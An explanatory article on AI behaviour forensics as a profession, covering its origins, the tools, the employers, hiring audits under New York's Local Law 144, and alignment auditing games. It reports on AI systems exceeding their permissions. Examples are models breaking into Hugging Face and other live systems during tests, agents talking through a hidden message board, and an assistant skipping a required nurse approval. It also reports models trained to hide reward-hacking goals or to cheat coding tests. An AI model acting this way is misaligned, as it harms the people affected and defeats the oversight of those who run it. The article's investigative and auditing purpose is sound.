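# AI behaviour forensics as a profession

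## What is AI behaviour forensics, and where did the idea come from?

AI behaviour forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has done something harmful or unexpected. An investigator works out what the system did and why, and the findings have to withstand a challenge from someone who wants them to be wrong.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to handle repeat prescriptions. One night the assistant renews a blood thinner for a patient whose doctor stopped the drug a week earlier. It sends the order to the pharmacy without the nurse's approval that the clinic's rules require, and the patient ends up in hospital with a bleed. The clinic brings in an investigator to find out what happened, why, and who or what is responsible.

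The pharmacy's records may show within an hour what happened, but finding out why is harder. Perhaps the doctor's letter never reached the files that the assistant searches. Perhaps the clinic's instructions were ambiguous about which orders need a nurse, or the company that built the underlying AI trained it in a way that favoured finishing a task over stopping to ask. These explanations put the blame on different parties, so the clinic, the software vendor and the AI developer each have a financial stake in the answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the task in much the same way, and adds that the findings must hold up in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, a standard that ordinary debugging never has to meet.

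### Two meanings of "AI forensics"

Researchers usually shorten the name to "AI forensics", which causes some confusion because many of them also use that term for applying AI to ordinary forensic work. A police examiner who has a language model sort a suspect's emails is doing AI forensics in that second sense. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) led a session on such work at DFRWS USA, a digital forensics conference. They discussed when an examiner can trust a model's output and which decisions a model should not drive at all, such as whether a picture shows a child.

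In AI behaviour forensics, investigators examine the AI system itself. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) separates "AI for digital forensics" from "digital forensics for AI". AI behaviour forensics falls under the second, though researchers disagree about how far the methods of digital forensics can be applied to it.

### A corporate forecast and a research proposal

The longer name comes from a June 2019 forecast by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2019), which predicted that 75% of large organisations would hire "AI behavior forensic, privacy and customer trust specialists" by 2023 to reduce the risk to their brands and reputations.

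Gartner mostly had bias in mind, meaning models that treat people differently by race, gender, age or location. It named Facebook, Google, Bank of America, MassMutual and NASA as organisations that were hiring forensic specialists or already had them. It said these specialists mainly look for bias before a model goes into use, then keep monitoring the model. The trade press also focused on bias. McCallion's *Companies to combat AI bias with forensic experts* illustrated the forecast with facial recognition software that classified black women as men and algorithms that refused loans because of where people lived. Most of this work is closer to auditing than to investigating after an event.

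The 75% figure is also a strange one to judge the forecast by, because it covers three kinds of specialist, while the headline of the press release mentions only "AI Behavior Forensic Experts". As the forecast is worded, a company that hired one privacy specialist would arguably count towards it.

Nobody, including Gartner, seems to have checked whether the forecast came true. The nearest evidence is a McKinsey survey from March 2025, in which 13% of organisations had hired AI compliance specialists and 6% had hired AI ethics specialists (AIwire, 2025). Those are not forensic jobs either. The hiring question in McKinsey's *The state of AI* also covers only the previous 12 months at organisations that use AI, including small ones, so it misses anyone who started earlier. An undated survey by an insurance broker, Gallagher's *How organizations are preparing their workforce for AI adoption*,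 got 46% for AI ethics officers by also counting existing employees who received the title. The forecast very probably failed if its headline is taken literally, but on a looser reading it could have come true without any company hiring someone to investigate an incident.

The research field started from a different worry. In December 2019, Baggili and Behzadan argued in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* that AI was spreading into critical technology faster than safety researchers could make it reliable, so failures were bound to increase and somebody would have to investigate them. They defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal methods for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about "failures in AI-enabled systems". They said an investigation should establish what sequence of events led to the failure, where it happened, whether malice played a part, who is responsible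 and whether anyone could have prevented it.

They also suggested that the fault might lie in the system's training, the application around it, the model itself, or the hardware, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and change a result. They borrowed the word "ballistics" from gun crime for one of their proposed sub-fields, which involves working out what type of model is involved and who made it.

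Their definition assumes that something failed. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC* that it leaves out an AI system that works exactly as intended while a criminal uses it as a tool. It also leaves out systems that somebody built or altered to do harm, which Schneider and Breitinger call "malicious by design". The first version of their paper, *AI Forensics* (2020), treats AI systems as possible suspects, and the published version reduces the matter to two questions: did the AI system cause the incident, and what triggered its action?

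Schneider and Breitinger describe a drone that films football matches. A normal drone keeps the referee in the centre of the picture. An attacker has altered this one to recognise a particular player by her shirt number and drop on her when she comes near the sideline, so that the attack looks like an accident. The investigator can watch the drone's memory while it processes images but has neither the source code nor the attacker's training data. The investigator can still show the drone similar footage and see whether its vision system reacts to the victim, whom a normal drone would not need to track.

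Such evidence is circumstantial. To judge its strength, Schneider and Breitinger ask how likely the suspect system is to take the observed actions compared with other models, which amounts to the ratio P(actions | suspect model) / P(actions | other models). If any drone of the type would have swerved at that moment, the ratio is near 1 and the reaction proves little.

### How the systems work

The drone in that example recognises images, but many of the systems that investigators now face run on language models and act on their own. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* recounts a case from July 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. Investigating such systems requires some vocabulary.

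A model is a very large mathematical function that turns numbers representing text or images into numbers representing a prediction. In a simple neural network, each layer multiplies its input x by a grid of numbers W, adds another set of numbers b and passes the result through a fixed function f. The output, f(Wx + b), becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers in W and b are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody writes them by hand, and an investigator cannot point to a single weight as the instruction to, for example, renew a prescription.

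Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Developers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which can help an investigator see how the model developed. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. The clinic's vendor might fine-tune a general model on medical correspondence.

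In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions in a practice environment, a scoring rule rates the results, and training makes the highly rated actions more likely. If the rule gives points for completed prescriptions and none for checking with a nurse, the model may learn not to check. Baggili and Behzadan list badly specified objectives among the major causes of AI failure, and they want investigators to have the training environment and its change history as well as the data.

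A language model on its own only produces text, and ordinary software turns it into an assistant. The system prompt contains standing instructions the operator places before each conversation, such as "never send an order without a nurse's approval". A retrieval store is a collection of documents, here the patients' letters and records. The software picks passages from it that look relevant and pastes them into the model's input. A tool call is a request the model writes in a fixed format, such as the name of the pharmacy's ordering function with a drug and a dose. The software then carries out the request.

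An agent is a model that works in a loop with such tools. It reads the situation, makes a tool call, reads the result and makes the next call, often for many steps with nobody watching. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined an agent called OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a virtual computer, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files the action had changed. They found the richest evidence in the transcripts. A transcript records the messages that went into a run, the model's outputs, the tool calls with their results and, where the software keeps it, the model's reasoning.

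That reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it answers or acts. Gruber and Hilgert regard it as the closest an investigator can get to an agent's intent, but they warn against taking it at face value. Providers increasingly encrypt the full reasoning and release only a summary, and a model's reasoning often omits the cues that shaped its answer.

The same request can also lead to different actions, even when nothing in the system has changed. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the clinic's assistant has a 90% chance of waiting for the nurse and a 10% chance of wrongly sending the order. An investigator who reruns the case ten times then has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no fault at all.

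Random drawing is only one reason an agent's behaviour is hard to reproduce. Gruber and Hilgert found that the text the software assembles for the model, from memory files and other documents, differs subtly between runs, and that outside services return different answers at different times. When they asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file instead. They fixed every variable under their control and still could not get identical behaviour, although the configuration files and folder layouts were the same each time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress that the provider of a commercial model may also have updated it since the incident without telling anyone.

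### A new discipline, or more digital forensics?

Baggili and Behzadan call AI forensics "a new discipline under AI safety" in their abstract, but a subfield of digital forensics in the body of the paper.

The case for digital forensics is that an AI system is a computer program and leaves traces in the same places as other programs. Staeves and colleagues listed the traces an AI system produces at each stage of its life, from planning to use, and matched them with questions an investigator might ask. They then rated how well existing techniques work. None of the twenty groupings in their table needs a new technique for collecting the evidence. Established methods are also enough to analyse what actions an AI system took, where its data came from and whether somebody swapped the model during deployment.

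Plain debugging can also explain a lot. If the doctor's letter was missing because a nightly job failed to load it into the retrieval store, a programmer could find the fault without knowing anything about neural networks. Even Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write of a "single discipline" that the literature has yet to unify, accept that existing forensic standards cover short-lived evidence and records of who handled it. They want to extend those standards to things like prompts and weights.

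The case for a separate discipline is that analysing the evidence often requires new techniques. Staeves and colleagues conclude that this is true for eleven of the same twenty groupings, including linking an AI system's action to what its user asked for. With ordinary software, a programmer can step through the code to the line that triggered an action, whereas a model's choice comes from billions of weights acting together. Staeves and colleagues add that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone gave it a trait deliberately or the trait emerged by accident in training. Methods for explaining a model's output exist, but nobody has yet evaluated their forensic value, and their unmeasured uncertainty would make them hard to defend in court.

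Examiners can also miss evidence by relying on habits from older work. Gruber and Hilgert give the example of an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. The researchers searched disk, memory and network traffic in the traditional way and did not treat the agents' reasoning as a category of evidence. Traditional software has no counterpart to reasoning traces, so a conventional checklist would not have prompted a search for them. The researchers recovered none, though AutoGen's makers had also dropped the logging that might have preserved them.

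The argument is partly about labels, and the ratings behind it are judgements. Staeves and colleagues derived their scheme from the literature and tried it on a single real case. They expect techniques to mature and the boundary to move. For now, the clinic's questions fall on both sides of it. Finding out what the assistant did is digital forensics, but finding out why may not be. Responsibility can depend on the cause, because without it an investigator cannot tie a malicious act by an AI system to a person.

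Staeves and colleagues therefore advise investigators to begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to leave the model until last. This is sensible advice for the clinic, because the logs may show that the doctor's letter never reached the assistant, in which case nobody needs to examine the model. But if the letter was in the model's input and the order went out anyway, the conventional evidence is no longer enough. Investigators then need model forensics, which is the study of why a model took a particular action, and above all whether it made a mistake or knowingly went against its user or developer.

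## Who does this work now, and what does the job consist of?

Few people, if any, have "AI behaviour forensics" as their job title. Those who do the work include security engineers, failure-analysis consultants and alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. Their employers want them to answer different questions. After the clinic's incident, the developer of the underlying model would want to know whether the same thing could happen to its other customers, while the clinic's insurer would mainly want to know whether the policy covers the loss.

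### The employers and their questions

AI developers are often the first to investigate because they have the models and many of the records. A developer's security team treats an incident much like a break-in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised for an engineer to lead its response to everything from outside attacks to insider threats. An alignment team tries to find out how the model interpreted what it was doing.

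The difference matters for three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a misconfigured test environment had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic's alignment assessment explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A security engineer would close the connection whatever Claude believed, while an alignment researcher would mainly try to establish what Claude believed.

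OpenAI has also given some of this work to a team that investigates misuse of its products. The company's job listing *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* (2026) advertises a post on that team, looking into cases where "models exhibit autonomous or agentic behavior".

The best-known investigator outside the developers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022 to test what advanced AI systems can do on their own. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another research organisation. Anthropic has since signed an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate its three incidents too. METR mainly seeks to learn what an incident reveals about the danger from such systems in general.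 It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to their models, which may affect its independence.

Governments have their own testers. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic, which developed the model, is also analysing the incident. A government body presumably wants to know whether the public is at risk and what it should require of developers.

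Consultancies work for the company that had the failure, or for its lawyers. Exponent (2026), an engineering firm that has investigated physical failures for more than 50 years, now offers the same service for AI systems. It promises to establish what went wrong, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Its description of the service sets out a procedure but no completed AI case, so it doesn't show that the investigations work. Exponent also provides expert advice in legal disputes. A lawyer who hires an expert needs an account of the cause that will survive questioning by the other side, and may need it only for the point that decides the case.

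Incident-response firms have the more urgent job of stopping the damage. Companies such as CrowdStrike already do this after cyberattacks. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect these firms to expand into AI or new ones to appear, but they call the capability "nascent". Stopping an agent can mean isolating it, returning it to an earlier safe state or patching it while it is still sending orders or leaking data. The lawyers and public relations consultants whom insurers send to a company after a data breach cannot do that.

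A company like the clinic, which runs somebody else's model, wants to know whether the fault is its own and whether it can safely switch the assistant back on. It can give an investigator its logs and settings but not the model's weights, so it may have to ask for help from the vendor or the developer, either of which could be responsible.

### The tasks

No employer seems to have published a complete list of an investigator's tasks. METR's job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, from around the end of August 2026, covers most of them, and Exponent's procedure and the insurance proposal cover much of the rest.

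| Task | Main skill | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Take the report | Recognising which odd behaviour matters | A dated note of who saw what |
| Define the scope | Turning a complaint into questions with answers | Written questions, a time window and a list of the access needed |
| Secure the records | Collecting and preserving digital evidence | Copies of logs, transcripts and settings, with a history of who handled them |
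| Build a timeline | Reading logs from many systems | A single sequence of events |
| Form and test explanations | Knowing how developers train and run models; designing experiments | Possible causes, with the test results for and against each |
| Judge how widespread the behaviour is | Statistics; searching large sets of transcripts | An estimate of how often it happens, and where |
| Recommend a fix and check it | Software engineering or model training | A change, with results from before and after |
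| Write the report | Explaining technical findings to outsiders | Findings, with how sure the investigator is of each |
| Defend it | Answering hostile questions about method | Testimony or written replies |

An investigation can go wrong before it begins if early warnings don't reach the people handling the incident. OpenAI says that in late May 2026 one of its teams saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

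Part of setting the scope is deciding how far back to look. The clinic could ask about one prescription or about every renewal since the vendor's last update, and answering the second question would take far more records. METR's agreement with Anthropic permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information, and it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Without those transcripts, METR would find it hard to tell whether the models had behaved the same way before.

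Exponent puts preserving the records ahead of defining the problem. That seems right when the system is still running, because an ordinary repair can destroy evidence. OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, as part of its response, and the rebuild wiped the agents' message board.

METR wants someone who can build the timeline by following an intrusion through cloud services, networks, individual machines and login records. The incidents it investigates can involve tens of thousands of actions, too many to read by hand, so the job includes building tools in which language models sort the transcripts, group similar behaviour and flag signs of deception. These tools also need checking. *METR DFIR Role*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin that is scathing about the advertisement, points out that METR admitted in its report on the OpenAI incident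 that its analysis agents often missed the important findings.

To test explanations, Exponent recommends re-creating the failure under controlled conditions, using the preserved data and settings. To limit randomness, the investigator fixes the "seed", the starting number from which software generates its random draws. This helps most when the investigator can run the model directly, because a customer of a commercial model may be unable to set the seed. Even with direct access, fixing the seed may not be enough for an agent, as Gruber and Hilgert found.

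To find out how widespread the behaviour is, investigators need records that different companies hold. The clinic's investigator can search past renewals for orders that no nurse approved. Only the vendor can run that search across all the clinics it serves, and perhaps only the developer can see whether the model skips approvals in products outside medicine.

A good fix for the clinic might be to leave the model unchanged and have the ordering software reject any request that lacks a nurse's approval code. If the vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions instead, somebody has to check that the change worked, which takes many reruns. At the 10% error rate assumed earlier, new instructions that made no difference would still have about a 5% chance of producing 29 correct runs in a row.

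A developer may respond to an incident by training the model further. OpenAI has advertised for a researcher who would study incidents and train models to take fewer harmful actions. Combining these tasks makes it easier to act on what the researcher learns from an incident, although someone else should probably judge whether the training worked.

The last two tasks demand the most from people who are used to internal debugging. METR wants findings that are rigorous enough for "lab boards, governments, and the public", and a court may be stricter still. Yet METR treats expert-witness work, experience of safety investigations like those into plane crashes, and skill in examining a model's internals as welcome extras. It requires a record of investigating severe security incidents from start to finish and a working knowledge of how frontier models are trained and deployed. METR seems to think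 it is easier to teach a digital forensics expert about models than to teach forensics to an expert on models.

### What an insurer wants from an "autopsy"

Trout and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a paying customer might want from an investigator, but they mostly describe a market they hope to see. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in that market growing.

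Their account starts with the claims adjuster, who checks whether a loss is covered and how much the insurer owes. Suppose the clinic's policy excludes errors that originate in the underlying model. The adjuster then has to find out whether the error came from the developer's model or from what the vendor built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same prompts on the model without the vendor's software, checking the fine-tuning data for inaccuracies, reviewing what the system retrieved, and seeing whether the system prompt put inappropriate pressure on the model.

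If the bare model, given the doctor's letter, also recommends renewing the blood thinner, the developer's model appears to be the source of the error and the exclusion may apply. The test is imperfect because it removes the tools and instructions the model had when it failed. It also requires the clinic to have kept the inputs. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion practically unenforceable unless insurers require such records in advance, and they expect few claims to be large enough to justify the full set of checks.

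They want much more for a thorough investigation, which they call an autopsy. The investigator first reconstructs the incident from the logs, including the agent's intermediate decisions and ideally its full chain of thought. Some of the evidence may be outside the customer's systems. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page diverted the agent, the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks.

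The investigator then looks for root causes at three levels. System factors include the training data and the design of the software around the model. Contextual factors are the outside conditions and inputs that triggered the failure. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed, reasoned or acted. A report that stops at "the chatbot hallucinated" is of little use to an insurer, because a poisoned training set and a badly written system prompt need different precautions.

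These categories suit accidents better than disobedience. An agent that understood the nurse rule and knowingly broke it has not obviously made a cognitive error, though its training might still count as a system factor. Whether the agent disobeyed deliberately may not matter to an insurer if the policy pays either way, but it matters to METR, which is why its advertisement includes tools that flag deception.

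Trout and colleagues also want investigators to examine the organisation. Investigators would ask whether the company used the system for something it was not designed to do, ignored warnings from testing or let staff rely on it too heavily. This approach comes from aviation, where investigators look at maintenance schedules and training as well as the part that broke.

Looking inside the model to see why it made a decision is the only component they think is unlikely to be practical soon. Researchers disagree about how reliable the interpretability tools for this are. The tools also need extensive access to the model, which developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse. For now, an insurer conducting an autopsy will therefore rely on logs, reruns and interviews, even though the most interesting question may be why the model made the decision.

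A company that expects a lawsuit may also want its lawyers to suppress the findings of an investigation, and Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want insurers to pre-approve panels of AI incident-response firms and encourage the creation of such firms where none exist.

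### Demand, pay and recruitment

Nobody seems to count these jobs, so the available figures mostly describe related ones. Pave, a pay-data company, tracks job titles at more than 9,000 companies. In Mediabistro's *The AI boom's quiet hiring spree*, Pave reports that internal audit rose from 0.057% to 0.089% of roles after October 2023, and information security operations from 0.14% to 0.24%. Pave attributes this growth to AI, largely because the timing fits. But internal auditors also check accounts and expenses, and the figures do not separate out those who examine AI systems. Exame (2026) describes AI auditing as a new career that draws in lawyers, statisticians and psychologists, but gives no hiring numbers. The work it describes is meant to catch problems before they cause harm.

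Job advertisements are better evidence that employers want investigators, though they don't show how many investigators employers want. METR's cyberforensics post pays between $402,048 and $578,583 a year, and OpenAI's abuse investigator post, advertised in April 2026, pays $288,000 to $320,000 plus equity. Neither advertisement uses Gartner's phrase "AI behaviour forensics", so a search for it would miss both.

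METR's salaries partly reflect its difficulty in recruiting. Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the obstacle was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard, which adds that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. At the time of the interview, METR had around 35 employees and was offering up to $503,000. The top of the later cyberforensics range is about 15% higher. In a Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), Barnes says she would ideally make the team many times larger.

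Barnes was talking about AI evaluators in general, so her complaint does not establish a shortage of forensic investigators. Money may also matter more to other evaluators than to METR. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are struggling with rapidly rising computing costs as well as the pace of development. Still, METR's advertisement describes teams of only two to five people, who spend up to several weeks inside a developer. Its staff also have evaluations and other research to do, so it could probably run only a few such investigations at a time.

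## How does the work overlap with model auditing and red-teaming?

Forensics shares many of its methods with auditing and red-teaming, so one organisation can investigate incidents and also test models that have not caused any, as METR does. An auditor checks a system or a company against stated criteria, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A red team tries to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the weakness before it causes harm.

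The clinic could use all three. Before switching the assistant on, the clinic might have a red team put contradictory letters in an invented patient's file to see whether the assistant renews a drug it shouldn't. Once a year, an auditor might go through 1,000 renewals and count how many lacked a nurse's approval. After the patient's bleed, the investigator has to explain one order.

| | Red-teaming | Auditing | AI behaviour forensics |
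|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A plan to release or change a system | A law, a contract or a developer's own policy | An incident |
| Question | Can we make it fail, and how? | Does it meet the criteria? | What did it do in this case, and why? |
| Access needed | Often only the ability to use the system | Records of outcomes for a bias audit; ideally weights and training data for a search for hidden goals | Records of the event and the exact version involved; sometimes the weights |
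| Product | A list of failures and the conditions that trigger them | A result for each criterion | An account of the event and its causes, with a level of confidence |
| Standard of proof | A failure that others can reproduce | Whatever the criteria specify, which may be very little | Findings that survive a challenge from someone with a stake in a different answer |

The three kinds of work differ most in their standards of proof. A red team can prove that a weakness exists with one reproducible failure, but finding no failure is much weaker evidence that there is no weakness. The clinic's auditor can report that 3 of 1,000 renewals lacked approval without knowing why. An investigator who blames the vendor's instructions has to show why they are a better explanation than the missing letter or the underlying model.

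### Do audits come before deployment?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate forensics from auditing mainly by timing. They describe auditing as "pre-deployment and prospective" and forensics as beginning after an incident. Their description of auditing fits some audits, such as the one Anthropic carried out on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it.

Many audits required by law overlap with forensic work because they examine systems after deployment and look at what the systems have already done. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits of their compliance. Millions of people already use those platforms. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year, and most of the auditors work from records of real applicants.

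Forensic work doesn't always follow an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention that companies also want forensic analysis of models during mergers, or when an investor or customer needs assurance about a vendor.

A better dividing line is whether somebody is trying to explain a specific event, which can be a pattern of behaviour as well as a single act. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks before it makes an unauthorised transaction. Explaining the steering is forensic work because it happened to particular clients at particular times.

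On this view, the same person can move from one kind of work to another in an afternoon. The clinic's auditor finishes her audit when she has counted the three unapproved renewals. If the clinic then asks her how they got through, she begins a forensic investigation. Red-teaming can turn into forensics just as quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began as a test of what OpenAI's models could do.

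### Auditing hiring tools in New York

Auditors can learn about a system in use without explaining its behaviour, as they do under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that helps to choose people for jobs or promotions if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

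DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. (DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law.) The auditor first works out a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio:

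impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 18 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. The selection rates are 0.18 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The men's ratio is 1, because theirs is the highest rate. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

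US regulators have long used 0.8 as a warning line, known as the four-fifths rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that it is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. The employer could still be sued, because a December 2025 amendment to state law expressly allows claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect.

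#### Who complied?

It is hard to find out how many employers obey the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, so two employers with identical software can have different duties if one gives the score less weight. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or put the report somewhere obscure.

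The city had the power to ask more questions but rarely used it. The New York State Comptroller examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

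The city has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and a new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). But better enforcement would solve only part of the problem. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. One difficulty, explained in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

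#### What did the audits show?

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from about the first 16 months of the law. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The other 47% of tools were not necessarily fair, because 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

The researchers calculated how much applicants who didn't state their sex could change the results. Suppose there were x of them, all women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be the number of known women it selected divided by (known women + x). If it selected them all, x would also be added to the numerator. In the example above, 40 such applicants would put the women's selection rate anywhere from 18/140 to 58/140. With the men's rate held at 0.30, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.43 to 1.38.

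Under these assumptions, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge are extreme, 70% of the ratios they tested could fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28%. Nobody outside the companies can say which assumption is closer to the truth.

Some of the audits may reveal nothing about the tool. The law allows made-up test data when there are too few real applicants, and in one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool applicants from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants, even if it uses a much stricter cut-off score than the others.

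#### Why the impact ratio can't explain the result

Even after a perfect audit, an investigator would still have most of the work to do, because a ratio of 0.6 could have several causes. The vendor may have trained the tool on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The tool may penalise gaps in employment, which could affect more women, or the employer may have advertised in places that attracted better-qualified men. The gap could also be due to chance, since a tool equally likely to select a man or a woman would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty.

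To choose between these explanations, somebody would have to examine the vendor's training data and how its software works. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and auditors typically lack this access because most employers lease their tools.

The impact ratio describes a group, so it doesn't explain why the tool rejected a particular woman. The tool could have rejected her for a reason unrelated to her sex, or because of her sex even if the audit found a ratio of 1 for women. An investigator would need her application, her score, the cut-off and the version of the tool that rejected her, and would then want to check whether changing only her sex changes the score.

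### Auditing models for hidden tendencies

Alignment auditing comes much closer to forensics. Researchers examine a model for tendencies that its developer didn't intend or doesn't know about, such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal. Their criterion is that the model shouldn't have harmful tendencies, but they don't know in advance which ones to look for.

They also can't easily tell what they have missed, so researchers hold auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a known flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the program that grades models during training, even by exploiting that program's errors, and to hide this goal.

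Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. This suggests that access to the weights and training data matters a great deal, but because only one team lacked it, the result could also reflect differences in skill or luck.

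#### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can play a given game only once before they know the answer. In July 2025, researchers at the company therefore tested AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three:

- An investigator, which tries to discover what is wrong with a model. It won the game from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time on its own, and 42% of the time when many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.
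- An evaluation builder, which receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish models that had the behaviour from models that did not.
- A red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once. It discovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, though a person still had to review the transcripts it produced.

The investigator's main weakness was fixating on its first ideas, which would be just as damaging when investigating a real incident. The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers developed it on the same game they used to test it.

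A single game can't show which tools work in general. To compare them more fairly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes a test because it contains the expected answers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on either example conversations or invented documents about the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

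An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them described the implanted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a special way of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
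| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't require access to the model's internals. Tools that did require it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

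This appears to conflict with the game from Marks and colleagues, in which the only team without internal access lost. The most likely explanation is that the winning teams could search the training data, while the *AuditBench* agent couldn't. Anthropic found that searching the training data and looking inside the model were both key to its agent's success on the same game. This gives investigators a reason to ask developers for training data as well as weights, though it rests on comparing two rather different experiments.

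Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can uncover the right evidence without helping the agent. One tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. In the models that cheated on coding tests, it found features about the format of programming problems, a strong clue. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

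The honesty adjustment did harm because the adjusted models often admitted to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show, and the agent wasted time on false leads. An investigator should be equally wary when a model confesses after an incident, particularly if someone changed the model to get the confession.

#### From games to real cases

Auditing games are easier than real investigations in two ways. An agent that makes ten guesses can succeed with only one right, whereas a report that listed ten possible causes would be of little use to a court. The players also know that something is wrong with the model, so they don't have to worry about reporting a fault in a model that has none.

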